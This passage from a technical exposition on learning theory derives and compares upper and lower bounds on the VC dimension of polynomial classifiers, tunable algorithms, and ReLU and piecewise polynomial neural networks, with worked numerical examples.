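The proof does not depend on the length or shape of the formula. If two parameter settings give every polynomial the same sign, they give the same answers, however the formula combines the conditions. The formula may differ from one example to the next, provided that s and d bound the conditions for every example.

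Goldberg and Jerrum use the class of unions of k balls in n-dimensional space as an example. It has k(n + 1) parameters and k conditions of degree 2, so its VC dimension is at most 2k(n + 1) log₂(16ek). For a single disc, k = 1 and n = 2, so the bound is 6 log₂(16e) ≈ 32.7. Since the VC dimension is an integer, it is at most 32.

### From 32 down to 3

Each simplification in the general argument loosens the bound, and for discs we can measure how much each one does so. As before, S(m, k) is the number of ways to choose at most k of m items.

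| Bound on the labellings of m points by discs | Largest m it allows |
|---|---|
| Goldberg and Jerrum's finished formula | 32 |
| (8edm/W)^W, solved directly | 25 |
| 2(2edm/W)^W, solved directly | 19 |
| 2(2d)^W · S(m, W) | 16 |
| d(2d − 1)^(W−1) · S(m, W) | 12 |
| S(m, 3), after a change of parameters | 3 |

Using the tidy formula adds 7 to the bound on the VC dimension, and recording zeros separately, which discs don't need, adds another 6. Estimating S(m, W) by (em/W)^W adds 3. Replacing Milnor's count of the pieces in an intersection with Anthony and Bartlett's rounder figure adds 4.

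The last 9 come from treating the disc's polynomial as an arbitrary quadratic. Replacing r with c = r² − a² − b² as the third parameter turns the polynomial into 2ax + 2by + c − x² − y², which is linear in a, b and c. The m surfaces are then planes in three-dimensional space, and in general position the intersection of any one, two or three of them is a single piece. The sum over subsets is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 + m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6, which is 8 at m = 3 and 15 at m = 4, one short of the 16 needed to shatter four points.

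Changing the parameters without also changing the piece count helps much less. Warren's bound with d = 1 still allows m = 15, because it allows for 16 pieces in each intersection, although each has only one. This kind of gap remains as classes grow. For a linear classifier with a large number W of parameters, the inequality allows m up to about 4.7W, while the VC dimension is W.

For larger problems, the finished formula gives the loosest bound on the VC dimension. With W = 1,000 and ds = 100, Goldberg and Jerrum's formula gives about 22,170, the inversion lemma about 13,270 and a direct search about 12,760. The theorem's leading factor of 2 is an artefact of the proof's split into two cases, so it is better to solve the inequality directly when a specific number is needed.

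### Why s and d enter through a logarithm

With one parameter, the polynomials for m examples have at most dsm roots in total, and these roots cut the line into at most dsm + 1 intervals. Shattering m examples takes 2^m different patterns, so one more example doubles the number required. Doubling d or s therefore raises the upper bound on m by about one. With W parameters, the bracket in Warren's bound has exponent W, so doubling d or s raises the upper bound on m by about W.

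Goldberg and Jerrum show that a class can use this allowance. They start from a de Bruijn sequence, a string of 0s and 1s in which every possible block of v digits occurs exactly once. For v = 3 one such sequence is 0001011100, with 1s in positions 4, 6, 7 and 8. The class has one parameter a and answers yes on x if x + a equals 4, 6, 7 or 8. On the examples 1, 2 and 3, setting a to 0, 1, …, 7 gives the eight blocks of three digits in turn, so the class shatters all three examples. With longer sequences, such a class shatters v examples using fewer than 2^v conditions and still only one parameter.

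The four equations in this example are equivalent to the single equation (x + a − 4)(x + a − 6)(x + a − 7)(x + a − 8) = 0, so one condition of degree 4 can replace four conditions of degree 1. Giving each of W parameters its own copy of the construction multiplies the number of shattered examples by W. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that for every W and s, and every d of at least 2, some class has a VC dimension within a constant factor of their upper bound.

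If a computer stores each parameter in b bits, the class contains at most 2^(Wb) functions, which gives a cruder bound of Wb on its VC dimension. Goldberg and Jerrum dismiss this bound as unenlightening because it depends on how the machine represents numbers and not on what the class computes. But with 32-bit parameters, it is smaller than their formula once ds exceeds about 3,000.

### Algorithms with tunable parameters

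Writing out a Boolean formula is awkward when a program produces the answer, so Goldberg and Jerrum also state their theorem for programs that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparisons. A value computed in t steps is a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most 2^t, because each step at most doubles the degree. A program that runs for t steps has at most 2^t different comparisons across all its branches. Putting s = d = 2^t into the theorem gives the bound 2W(2t + log₂ 8e), so the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to W times the running time. Anthony and Bartlett point out that the result fails if the program can also round a number down to an integer in one step.

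Running time often gives loose bounds on s and d. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra*, use the term GJ algorithm for a program that uses only arithmetic operations and sign tests. Its degree Δ is the highest degree of any ratio of polynomials it computes, and its predicate complexity Λ is the number of distinct ratios whose sign it tests. If, for every example and threshold, such an algorithm can decide whether the output exceeds the threshold, then the pseudodimension is at most a constant times W log(ΔΛ). For example, finding the smallest of k numbers takes about k steps, so the running-time bound is proportional to Wk. The refined bound is proportional to W log k, because the algorithm tests only the signs of the k(k − 1)/2 pairwise differences.

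The program may also use any fact about the example, including the exact solution of the problem it poses, without increasing the bound, because only the program's dependence on the parameters affects the bound.

Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner studied how much data it takes to tune a sketching matrix, a small matrix used to compress a large one for fast approximation. The approximation uses a decomposition that no GJ algorithm computes exactly, so they substituted an iterative method that comes within ε of the same error. This let them bound the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the pseudodimension in which outputs must clear their thresholds by a margin. Their bound included a factor of the number of rows of the sketching matrix, because their program might test any subset of the rows for independence, and the number of subsets is exponential in the number of rows. Sakaue and Oki (2022),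 in *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation*, found a program for that step in which the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of rows. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of tests, the factor fell from the number of rows to its logarithm.

Researchers now apply the same tool to the settings of training algorithms, such as step sizes, as in *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* and *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026). Here each "example" is a whole training problem, and W is the number of settings, which is usually small.

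The analysis is harder when the program must first optimise something else. Suppose a setting a determines a loss, and the final score is the lowest loss that any choice of n model weights achieves. "The score is at least τ" then means "for every choice of weights, the loss is at least τ", which is not a Boolean formula in a. Algebraic procedures can eliminate the "for every", but they produce many more polynomials of much higher degree. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) does this for piecewise polynomial losses. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, instead count the connected cells on which the whole statement is either always true or always false. For W settings and degree Δ, this reduces the degree-dependent part of the bound from W²n log Δ to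 Wn log Δ, which matches a known lower bound.

### Errors to look for

Because Warren's bound can fail when there are fewer polynomials than parameters, a search for the largest m must start from m = W, where the inequality always holds, and work upwards. A search that starts lower can stop immediately and give a VC dimension that is far too small. Goldberg and Jerrum don't check in their published proof that there are enough polynomials. Their result is still correct, because their bound always exceeds 8W and so holds whenever v is smaller than W. Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner treat this case separately.

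The degree d in Warren's bound is the degree in the parameters, not the inputs. After the change of parameters, the disc's polynomial has degree 2 in the inputs and degree 1 in the parameters, so using d = 2 gives a valid but looser bound. Using the degree in the inputs can also make a proof invalid. A product of L weights and one input has degree 1 in the input but degree L in the weights, so a bound computed with d = 1 is unjustified. Goldberg and Jerrum state their theorem with the degree in inputs and parameters together, which is never less than the degree in the parameters alone.

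The count has to include every condition that involves the example, even a test that only decides which formula to use next, because each one becomes a different polynomial for each of the m examples. It also has to include all the tests the program could perform, not just those performed in one run. In the de Bruijn class, at most one equation holds for any given x and a, but setting s = 1 for that reason would give the wrong answer. The three-valued bound would then be 8em, which falls below 2^m at m = 8, yet a sequence of 263 digits gives a class with one parameter that shatters eight examples. Conditions on the parameters alone, such as limits on their size, need counting only once because they are the same for every example.

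## Counting for ReLU and other piecewise polynomial networks

The output of a ReLU network is not a polynomial in its parameters, so Warren's bound does not apply to it directly. Consider a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output unit. Each ReLU unit has two weights and a bias, and the output unit has three weights and a bias, so W = 13. For a fixed example x, let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the inputs to the ReLU units, each of them a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a bias. The network computes

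v₁·max(0, h₁) + v₂·max(0, h₂) + v₃·max(0, h₃) + c.

Where only h₁ is positive, this equals v₁h₁ + c. Where all three are positive, it equals v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + c. The eight on/off combinations divide parameter space into eight zones, each with a different polynomial of degree at most 2.

A second example also has eight zones, with different boundaries. Over m examples there are 3m on/off choices. If all 2^(3m) combinations could occur, counting them would be useless, because 2^(3m) is larger than the trivial bound of 2^m. But the zone boundaries are the surfaces where some hᵢ is zero, and each hᵢ is a polynomial in the parameters, so Warren's bound limits how many combinations can occur. The same is true for any activation function that is polynomial on each of finitely many pieces.

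We can use this either by putting every condition that might matter into one Boolean formula and counting once, or by fixing the on/off choices one layer at a time and counting at every layer.

### One formula for the whole network

Suppose the activation function has p pieces, each of degree at most d. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues order the U units so that each unit comes after the units it reads. They call the piece that contains a unit's input the state of that unit. At most p polynomial conditions determine the state of the first unit. The input to the second unit is a different polynomial for each state of the first, so determining the second unit's state takes up to p conditions for each of those states. Repeating this for every unit gives fewer than (1 + p)^U conditions in total. Each joint state of the units adds one more condition, the sign of the output.

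The total is below 2(1 + p)^U, and every polynomial has degree at most D, where D is the larger of U + 1 and 2d^U. Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem on Boolean formulas then bounds the VC dimension by

2W log₂(16e · D · (1 + p)^U).

The number of conditions is exponential in U, but the bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so for fixed p and d it is O(WU).

An older bound of O(W²) follows from Goldberg and Jerrum's running-time theorem, which gives a bound proportional to W times the running time. Evaluating a network takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus a few tests per unit, so the running time is proportional to W. In a network, unlike a general program, only the units branch and the degree rises only from one unit to the next, so U can replace the running time in the bound. Each unit has at least a bias, so U is never more than W. In a fully connected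 network with 1,000 units per layer, U is about a thousandth of W.

### Splitting parameter space layer by layer

Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov published the layer-by-layer argument in 1998 in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues later sharpened it into the version below.

Let the activation function have q breakpoints (the boundaries between its pieces) and degree at most d on each piece, with d at least 1. ReLU has q = 1 and d = 1. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues use p for the number of pieces in the formula argument but for the number of breakpoints here, which matters when putting numbers into their theorems. Layer i has kᵢ units. The last layer, L, is a single output unit with no activation function. Let Wᵢ be the total number of parameters in layers 1 to i, so W_L = W. Fix the m examples.

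We show by induction on n that we can divide parameter space into regions such that, within each region and for each example, the input to each unit in layer n is a single polynomial in the first Wₙ parameters, of degree at most 1 + (n − 1)d^(n−1).

For n = 1, the parameter space does not need to be divided. The examples are fixed, so the input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of constants plus a bias, which has degree 1 in the parameters over the whole space. The step from layer n to layer n + 1 has four parts.

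1. Choose one of the current regions. For every unit in layer n, every example and every breakpoint t, take the polynomial "input minus t". That makes kₙmq polynomials.
2. By Warren's bound, these polynomials have at most 2(2e·kₙmq·(1 + (n − 1)d^(n−1))/Wₙ)^(Wₙ) sign patterns. Split the region into one part for each pattern.
3. Within each part, the input to every unit in layer n stays on one piece of the activation function for every example. The unit's output is therefore a single polynomial too. Its degree is at most d times the degree of the input, which is at most nd^n.
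4. A unit in layer n + 1 multiplies such outputs by its weights and adds its bias. This raises the degree by one, to at most 1 + nd^n, and brings in the parameters of layer n + 1 as new variables. That is the claim for n + 1.

The polynomials in part 1 differ between regions because the outputs of earlier layers do. Warren's bound depends only on the number of polynomials, their degree and the number of variables, so the same bound holds in every region. It applies to the sign patterns over the whole parameter space, which include those inside any one region. The regions need not be connected, since the argument requires only that the signs be constant on each.

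After L − 1 layers, the output of the network on each example is, within each region, a single polynomial of degree at most 1 + (L − 1)d^(L−1). Warren's bound for these m polynomials limits the number of labellings within one region. Multiplying by the number of regions, which is itself a product over the layers, bounds the growth function by

the product, for i = 1 to L, of 2(2em·kᵢq·(1 + (i − 1)d^(i−1))/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ).

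For ReLU, the degree factor for layer i is i. On each piece, a ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so only multiplication by the next layer's weights raises the degree. In the 13-parameter network, W₁ = 9 and W₂ = 13, and the product is 2(2e·3m/9)⁹ · 2(2e·2m/13)¹³.

### The theorem and its effective depth

To turn the product into a VC dimension, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues first merge its factors with the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The merged bound is 2^L(2eqRm/ΣWᵢ)^(ΣWᵢ), where ΣWᵢ = W₁ + … + W_L, and R is the sum over the layers of kᵢ(1 + (i − 1)d^(i−1)). The lemma that solved 2^m ≤ 2^t(mr/w)^w for m now applies, with t = L, w = ΣWᵢ and r = 2eqR. They write L̄ for ΣWᵢ/W and call it the effective depth. Their theorem states that a network with more than two units has VC dimension at most

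L + L̄W log₂(4eqR log₂(2eqR)).

For ReLU, R is the sum of i·kᵢ, which is at most U². The bound is therefore O(L̄W log U), and since L̄ is at most L, it is also O(WL log W).

The effective depth L̄ lies between 1 and L and depends on where the parameters are. A parameter in layer i belongs to Wᵢ, Wᵢ₊₁ and so on up to W_L, so the sum counts it L − i + 1 times. A first-layer weight affects the inputs of every later layer, so it remains a variable each time the induction applies Warren's bound, whereas a weight of the output unit is a variable only in the final count. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters in five layers, with 960 in one layer and 10 in each of the others. L̄ is 4.9 if the large layer comes first and 1.1 if it comes last, which makes the bound more than four times smaller.

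Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues argue that this difference is not an artefact of the proof, because the networks they construct with nearly the largest possible VC dimension also have most of their parameters near the input.

For most networks, the layer-by-layer bound on the VC dimension is far smaller than the bound from a single formula. A network with 1,000 inputs, nine hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and one output unit has about nine million parameters. Its formula bound is about 257 billion and its layer-by-layer bound is about 1.25 billion. Roughly, the formula bound has a factor of U, the depth times the average width, where the layer-by-layer bound has a factor of the effective depth times a logarithm. The formula bound is therefore smaller only when the layers are very narrow. With two inputs, 100 hidden layers of two units each and one output (603 parameters), the formula bound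 is about 400,000 and the layer-by-layer bound is about 641,000. When the depth is proportional to W, the layer-by-layer bound is of order W² log W, which is worse than Goldberg and Jerrum's W².

### How the bound came down

For networks of threshold units, the count needs no high-degree polynomials. Thomas Cover obtained a bound of order W log W in 1968. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, go through the units in order. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways the first unit can label the m examples. Once we fix one of these labellings, the next unit is a linear classifier on m fixed inputs, so the lemma applies again. Multiplying over all the units gives at most (Uem/W)^W labellings and a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eU). The exponent is W rather than a multiple of W because a unit's parameters affect later units only through its 0s and 1s.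 If we replace the ReLU units in the 13-parameter network by threshold units, the bound on the VC dimension is 89.

The step that makes this possible fails for ReLU because the units' outputs still vary with the parameters after we fix which units are on. The next layer's inputs therefore depend on all the parameters up to that point.

Goldberg and Jerrum's W² was the first explicit polynomial bound that covered piecewise polynomial units at any depth. It is weaker than W log W by almost a factor of W, and for threshold networks they call it "an admittedly weaker result". When Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov took up the problem, Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag had already exhibited networks whose VC dimension does grow like W², but the depth of those networks grows with W. The 1998 argument treats the depth as a separate quantity. Its theorem bounds the VC dimension by

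2WL log₂(2eWLqU) + 2WL² log₂(1 + d) + 2L,

which is O(WL log W + WL²) for fixed q and d. For a fixed number of layers this is W log W, the same order as for threshold units. The gain over W² comes from applying Warren's bound once per layer, with an exponent of at most W each time, so that the bound contains L factors with exponent W and the number of units appears only inside a logarithm.

The WL² term comes from the bound on the degrees. Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov bound the degree at layer n by (1 + d)^(n−1). The logarithm of this bound grows linearly with n, so its sum over the layers grows as L². For ReLU the bound is 2^(n−1), but the true degree is at most n, because a ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. At layer 20 these bounds are 524,288 and 20, with base-2 logarithms of 19 and 4.3. Using the bound n removes the WL² term for piecewise linear units and leaves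 WL log W.

Two smaller changes also improve the bound. The 1998 proof rounds every exponent Wᵢ up to W at the end. Keeping the separate values replaces L with the effective depth. The newer lemma for solving the inequality removes a factor of 2. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues published the final version in 2019 and used explicit networks to show that the result is within a constant factor of the best possible unless the depth is almost as large as W. Their O(WU) bound is tight in the same sense.

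### The 13-parameter network in numbers

The network from the start of this section has U = 4 units, including the output, and L = 2 layers. Each of the following is an upper bound on its VC dimension.

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Goldberg and Jerrum's running-time theorem, 22 steps | 1,259 |
| 1998 layer-by-layer theorem | 583 |
| General formula theorem, 162 conditions of degree 5 | 366 |
| Formula written by hand, 11 conditions of degree 2 | 231 |
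| Layer-by-layer theorem with effective depth | 178 |
| Layer-by-layer product, solved directly for m | 169 |
| The 11 conditions with 2(2edms/W)^W, solved directly | 134 |
| Three redundant parameters removed, planes counted exactly | 77 |

The figure of 366 comes from setting p = 2, which gives 2·3⁴ = 162 conditions of degree at most 5, and 2·13·log₂(8e·5·162) ≈ 366.7. For 178, R = 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 and ΣWᵢ = 9 + 13 = 22, so the theorem gives 2 + 22 log₂(20e log₂(10e)) ≈ 178.4. The effective depth is 22/13 ≈ 1.7. The product of two Warren bounds is slightly more than 2^169 at m = 169 and less than 2^170 at m = 170.

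The general formula theorem is loose here because it allows each unit to depend on all the earlier ones, whereas the three ReLU units don't depend on one another. Three conditions determine which units are on, and eight more give the sign of the output for each on/off combination. With these 11 conditions of degree 2, Goldberg and Jerrum's formula gives 231. None of the conditions is an equation, so we can instead use the yes/no form of Warren's bound and solve it directly, which gives 134.

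So for this network a single count gives a better bound than counting layer by layer. Its exponent is 13, while the exponents in the layer-by-layer product add up to 22, though it needs eight output polynomials per example instead of one. That number grows quickly with more hidden units, because n units have 2^n on/off combinations. For networks of the same shape with two inputs and six hidden units, the single count bounds the VC dimension by 333 and the layer-by-layer argument by 350. With seven hidden units the bounds are 417 and 413, and the layer-by-layer bound remains the smaller one as more units are added.

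The last row uses the fact that multiplying all the parameters of a hidden ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. We can therefore rescale every nonzero outgoing weight to 1 or −1. If a unit's outgoing weight is 0, we can set its own parameters to 0 and its outgoing weight to 1. This leaves eight choices of signs and 10 real parameters. For each choice of signs, all the polynomials are linear, and there are 10m + 1 of them because the output with every unit off is the bias c for all the examples. The number of labellings is then at most 8·S(10m + 1, 10), where S is the sum of binomial coefficients that counts the cells made by planes. This bound is less than 2^m for all m ≥ 78.

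*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that this rescaling is usually the only continuous redundancy. For nearly all ReLU architectures, the number of independent parameter changes that affect the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which here is 13 − 3 = 10. This correction is negligible in a large network, where a hidden unit with 1,000 parameters loses only one of them. Most of the improvement from 134 to 77 comes from the polynomials becoming linear after rescaling, which does not happen with more than one hidden layer.

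The VC dimension of this network is at least 7, because the network can produce every labeling of seven points on a circle. The yes points form at most three runs, and a line can cut off each run from the rest of the circle. We assign one such line to each ReLU unit, set the outgoing weights to 1, and make c slightly negative. The VC dimension is therefore between 7 and 77. According to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), one hidden layer of n ReLU units has VC dimension exactly n + 1 if there is one input, although it has 3n + 1 parameters. With four or more inputs, the VC dimension grows like n log n. With two or three inputs, as here, the order of growth is uncertain, because the known lower bound is proportional to n and the upper bound to n log n.

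### Structured weight matrices

The induction still works if the entries of the weight matrices are polynomials in a smaller set of parameters. The regions and the counts are as before, but W is the size of the smaller set and the degrees can change. The simplest case is weight sharing, as in convolutional networks, where each shared weight is a single variable and the degrees stay the same.

Thomas, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compressed Transforms with Low Displacement Rank*, apply the argument to polynomials of large degree. They build an n-by-n weight matrix from two sparse matrices A and B, each with n adjustable entries, and two n-by-r matrices G and H. They apply the powers of A and B up to n − 1 to the columns of G and H, so an entry of the weight matrix can have degree up to 2n in the parameters. Each of these layers adds up to 2n to the degree, compared with 1 for a layer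 of an ordinary ReLU network.

With n = 1,000 and r = 4, such a matrix has 10,000 parameters instead of 1,000,000. The degree bound is 2,000 times larger, but the degree appears only inside the logarithm, so this adds only about 11 to the logarithm. Thomas and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is still O(WL log W), where W is now the number of stored parameters, so the bound falls by nearly the same factor as the parameter count.

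They also extend the proof to matrices M defined indirectly by the equation AM − MB = GHᵀ. The entries of M are ratios of polynomials of degree about n². A ratio a/b has the same sign as the product ab, so Warren's bound applies to these products, which have twice the degree.

### Units of higher degree

When an activation function has pieces of degree 2 or more, the degrees grow exponentially with depth. The squared ReLU unit computes max(0, x)². If its input has degree D, its output has degree 2D and the next layer's input has degree 2D + 1, so the degrees are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, reaching 2^n − 1 at layer n. More careful counting cannot reduce this to n, as it can for ReLU. The logarithm of the degree is about n, so layer n contributes up to nW to the bound, and the sum over the layers is of order WL². The best layer-by-layer bound for such units is therefore still the 1998 bound, O(WL²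 + WL log W). The formula bound O(WU) is better when the network has more layers than units per layer, since U is then less than L².

*On the Dimension-Free Approximation of Deep Neural Networks for Symmetric Korobov Functions* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies the layer-by-layer argument to both ReLU and squared ReLU networks. The training data are gradients of an unknown function, so the sign patterns to count are those of the networks' derivatives with respect to an input coordinate. On a region where every unit stays on one piece of its activation, the formula for each activation's derivative is also fixed, so the network's derivative is a polynomial there and the partition needs no further conditions. For networks of width N and depth L, the pseudodimension bounds grow, up to logarithms, like L²N² for ReLU and L³N² for squared ReLU. Such a network has W ≈ LN² parameters, so these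 are again WL and WL².

Researchers still use the older bounds for this family. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses an upper bound on the VC dimension of networks whose units compute max(0, x)^k to show how many parameters it takes to approximate smooth functions. The bound is the smaller of a constant times W² and a constant times L²W ln(2W), where the constants depend on k. The second is smaller for shallow networks, and the first is smaller, ignoring the constants, when L² ln(2W) exceeds W.

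## Checking the bound against networks that shatter many points

An upper bound on the VC dimension can be far above the true value. For discs, the general formula gave 32, but the true value is 3. To judge the bounds for deep networks, we need a lower bound, which we get by building a network and a set of examples that it shatters. The standard construction is bit extraction, which stores many labels in the binary digits of one weight and uses the network's depth to read them back.

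### How bit extraction works

Suppose we want to give arbitrary labels to n·m examples. We arrange the labels in a table with n rows and m columns, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The example for row j and column i is a pair of lists of lengths n and m. The first list has a 1 at position j, the second has a 1 at position i, and all other entries are 0.

1. Write each row of the table as a binary fraction. The row 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. These n fractions are the weights of the first unit.
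2. The first unit multiplies the first list by its weights and adds up the results. Only position j holds a 1, so the output is the fraction for row j.
3. The next layers read the digits in order. The first digit is 1 exactly when the number is at least ½. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit leaves a fraction made of the remaining digits. Starting from 0.6875, the digits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the successive remainders are 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5.
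4. For each column t, one ReLU unit computes max(0, digit t + entry t of the second list − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. The sum of these outputs is digit i, the label we wanted.

To produce a different labelling, we change only the n stored weights. All the other parameters stay the same.

Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov turned an idea of Goldberg and Jerrum's into a network of any chosen depth. It uses threshold units to decide each digit and linear units to carry the remainder, with about two layers and ten parameters per digit. The construction shows that some network with L layers and W parameters has VC dimension at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋, provided W is at least 10L − 14. The linear units are essential because a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, so it cannot pass on the digits that are still unread.

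### Ten thousand points from 1,322 parameters

A ReLU unit is continuous, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at ½. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues approximate the jump with steep ramps. Writing σ(x) for max(0, x), they use

σ(1 − σ((a − x)/ε)) + σ(1 − σ((x − b)/ε)) − 1,

which equals 1 for x between a and b and 0 once x is more than ε outside that interval. The stored numbers are multiples of 2^(−m), so with ε = 2^(−m−2) none of them ever falls on a ramp.

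Their theorem lets the network read r digits at each step. With k = ⌈m/r⌉ steps, a ReLU network with 3 + 5k layers and

2 + n + 4m + k((11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2)

parameters shatters mn points. Take r = 1, n = 1,000 stored weights and m = 10 digits in each. The first unit has 1,001 parameters, counting its bias. Each of the ten digits costs 28 parameters and five layers, and the final selection costs 41 parameters and two layers. The total is 1,322 parameters in 53 layers, and the network shatters 10,000 points, or about 7.6 per parameter.

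The network has 132 units, so the single-formula theorem bounds its VC dimension by about 586,000. The layer-by-layer theorem gives about 1.17 million, because most of the parameters are in the first layer, which makes the effective depth 46 out of a possible 53. Counting one on/off condition for each ReLU unit and solving Warren's inequality directly lowers the bound to about 195,000. The true VC dimension of this architecture is between that bound and the lower bound of 10,000. Such bounds are called tight only up to a constant factor, and here that factor leaves a wide range.

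The case r = 1 also shows that the O(WU) bound has the right order. The network has on the order of m units and m + n parameters, and it shatters mn points. We can choose m and n to match any given U and W, up to constants.

### Reading several digits at a time

To read r digits at once, the network cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and tests all of them in parallel. The part that contains the number determines its first r digits. With r = 2, the number 0.6875 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so its first two digits are 1 and 0, and the remainder is 4 × 0.6875 − 2 = 0.75. A step still takes five layers whatever r is, but the number of parameters it needs grows like r·2^r.

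Suppose we have 10,000 parameters and 53 layers, enough depth for ten steps. The theorem then gives the following.

| Digits per step, r | Digits per weight, m | Parameters spent on reading | Stored weights, n | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 322 | 9,678 | 96,780 |
| 2 | 20 | 662 | 9,338 | 186,760 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,322 | 8,678 | 260,340 |
| 4 | 40 | 2,662 | 7,338 | 293,520 |
| 5 | 50 | 5,442 | 4,558 | 227,900 |

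Beyond r = 4, the reading machinery needs so many more weights that the network shatters fewer points, despite the extra digits. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues set r to ½ log₂(W/L) in general, which is 3.8 here. The reading machinery then needs on the order of √(WL)·log(W/L) parameters, which is small compared with W when W is much larger than L. Nearly all W parameters remain free to store digits, and each stores about (L/16)·log₂(W/L) of them. The network therefore shatters on the order of WL log(W/L) points. Earlier lower bounds were WL, from the 1998 construction, and W log W.

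Akito Sakurai stated a similar bound in 1998, in *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks*. For activation functions with q pieces of degree at most d, his bound is of order WL log(dqU/L), where U is the number of units. The later bound has W in place of U. Sakurai only outlined the proof, and Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues do not cite his paper.

For transformers, Yang and colleagues obtain a comparable lower bound by having attention look up strings of labels written in the input.

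### Why the construction cannot do better

A better-designed network might read more digits from each weight. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues prove a limit on this by considering only the last binary digit. Multiplying the stored fraction by 2^m gives a whole number x between 0 and 2^m − 1, whose last digit is 0 if x is even and 1 if x is odd. As x increases from 0 to 2^m − 1, the last digit changes 2^m − 1 times, so the output of the part of the network that reads it must cross ½ at least that many times.

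With all the parameters fixed, the network is a function of x alone. With ReLU units, this function consists of straight pieces, and each piece crosses ½ at most once. The network therefore needs at least 2^m − 1 pieces.

The number of pieces cannot grow too quickly with size. The input to a ReLU unit is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and the sum can bend only where one of its terms does. On each straight piece the sum crosses zero at most once, so applying max(0, ·) at most doubles the number of pieces. By induction, a unit in layer i has at most 2^i pieces for every path that leads to it from the input. If cᵢ connections enter layer i, there are at most (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)…(1 + c_L) paths to the output. This product is largest when the connections are spread evenly over the layers, so it is at most (2W/L)^L. Putting these together, the network has at most (4W/L)^L pieces, and

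m ≤ L log₂(4W/L).

(The published version counts three pieces where two are enough and has 26 in place of 4.) A network can store digits in at most W weights, so bit extraction can never shatter more than about WL log₂(4W/L) points. This limit concerns only the order of growth. For 10,000 parameters and 53 layers, it allows about 500 digits per weight, while the best network in the table reads 40.

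The argument doesn't use Warren's bound, which counts regions in the space of all the parameters. It fixes the parameters and counts the breakpoints of a function of one input, so it rules out only better versions of bit extraction. Some other construction could still come closer to the upper bound. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar kind of limit on how many bits of a real number a softmax transformer can access.

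### What is settled and what is open

Up to constant factors, the largest VC dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers lies between these bounds.

| Activation function | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| Polynomial of degree d ≥ 2, a single piece | WL log d | WL log d |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomial of degree 2 or more | WL log(W/L) | WL² + WL log W |

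For threshold units, Wolfgang Maass proved the lower bound in 1994 with three-layer networks on binary inputs, and Sakurai had shown that two layers are enough for real inputs. The W log W limit assumes that each unit has its own weights. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, study one threshold unit that reads the last d bits of a string, appends its answer and repeats. Each step tests one of 2^d possible linear conditions on the d weights, so counting the cells made by 2^d planes limits the VC dimension to order d². They use bit extraction to prove that the VC dimension reaches this order after d² steps, compared with d for a single step.

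Their unit reads a row of labels, stored as a whole number, from the highest binary digit down. If the number is 21 and the digits found so far add up to 16, the unit tests whether 21 − 16 is at least 4. It is, so the digit worth 4 is 1 and the running total becomes 20. The guaranteed number of points is d²/3024², which exceeds d only when d is above nine million, so we learn something about growth from the result but very little about networks of ordinary size.

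For piecewise linear units, the two bounds agree up to a constant whenever L is below, say, W^0.99, because log(W/L) and log W are then of the same order. They also agree when L is proportional to W, because Goldberg and Jerrum's O(W²) bound is then the tighter upper bound. They can differ only in the narrow range where L grows faster than W^0.99 but more slowly than W, as W/log W does, and then by at most a logarithmic factor. Networks used in practice have far fewer layers than that.

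The gap is more serious for higher degrees. With a million parameters in 100 layers, again ignoring constants, the upper bound is about nine times the lower one, and for deeper networks the ratio grows roughly like L divided by a logarithm. Neither breakpoints nor high degree alone gives a VC dimension of order WL². Piecewise linear units have breakpoints but degree 1, and their VC dimension is of order WL log W. For polynomial units, which have high degree but no breakpoints, Sakurai showed that it is of order WL log d. The upper bound in the polynomial case follows from a single application of Warren's theorem, because the network's output is one polynomial in the weights with degree of order d^L.

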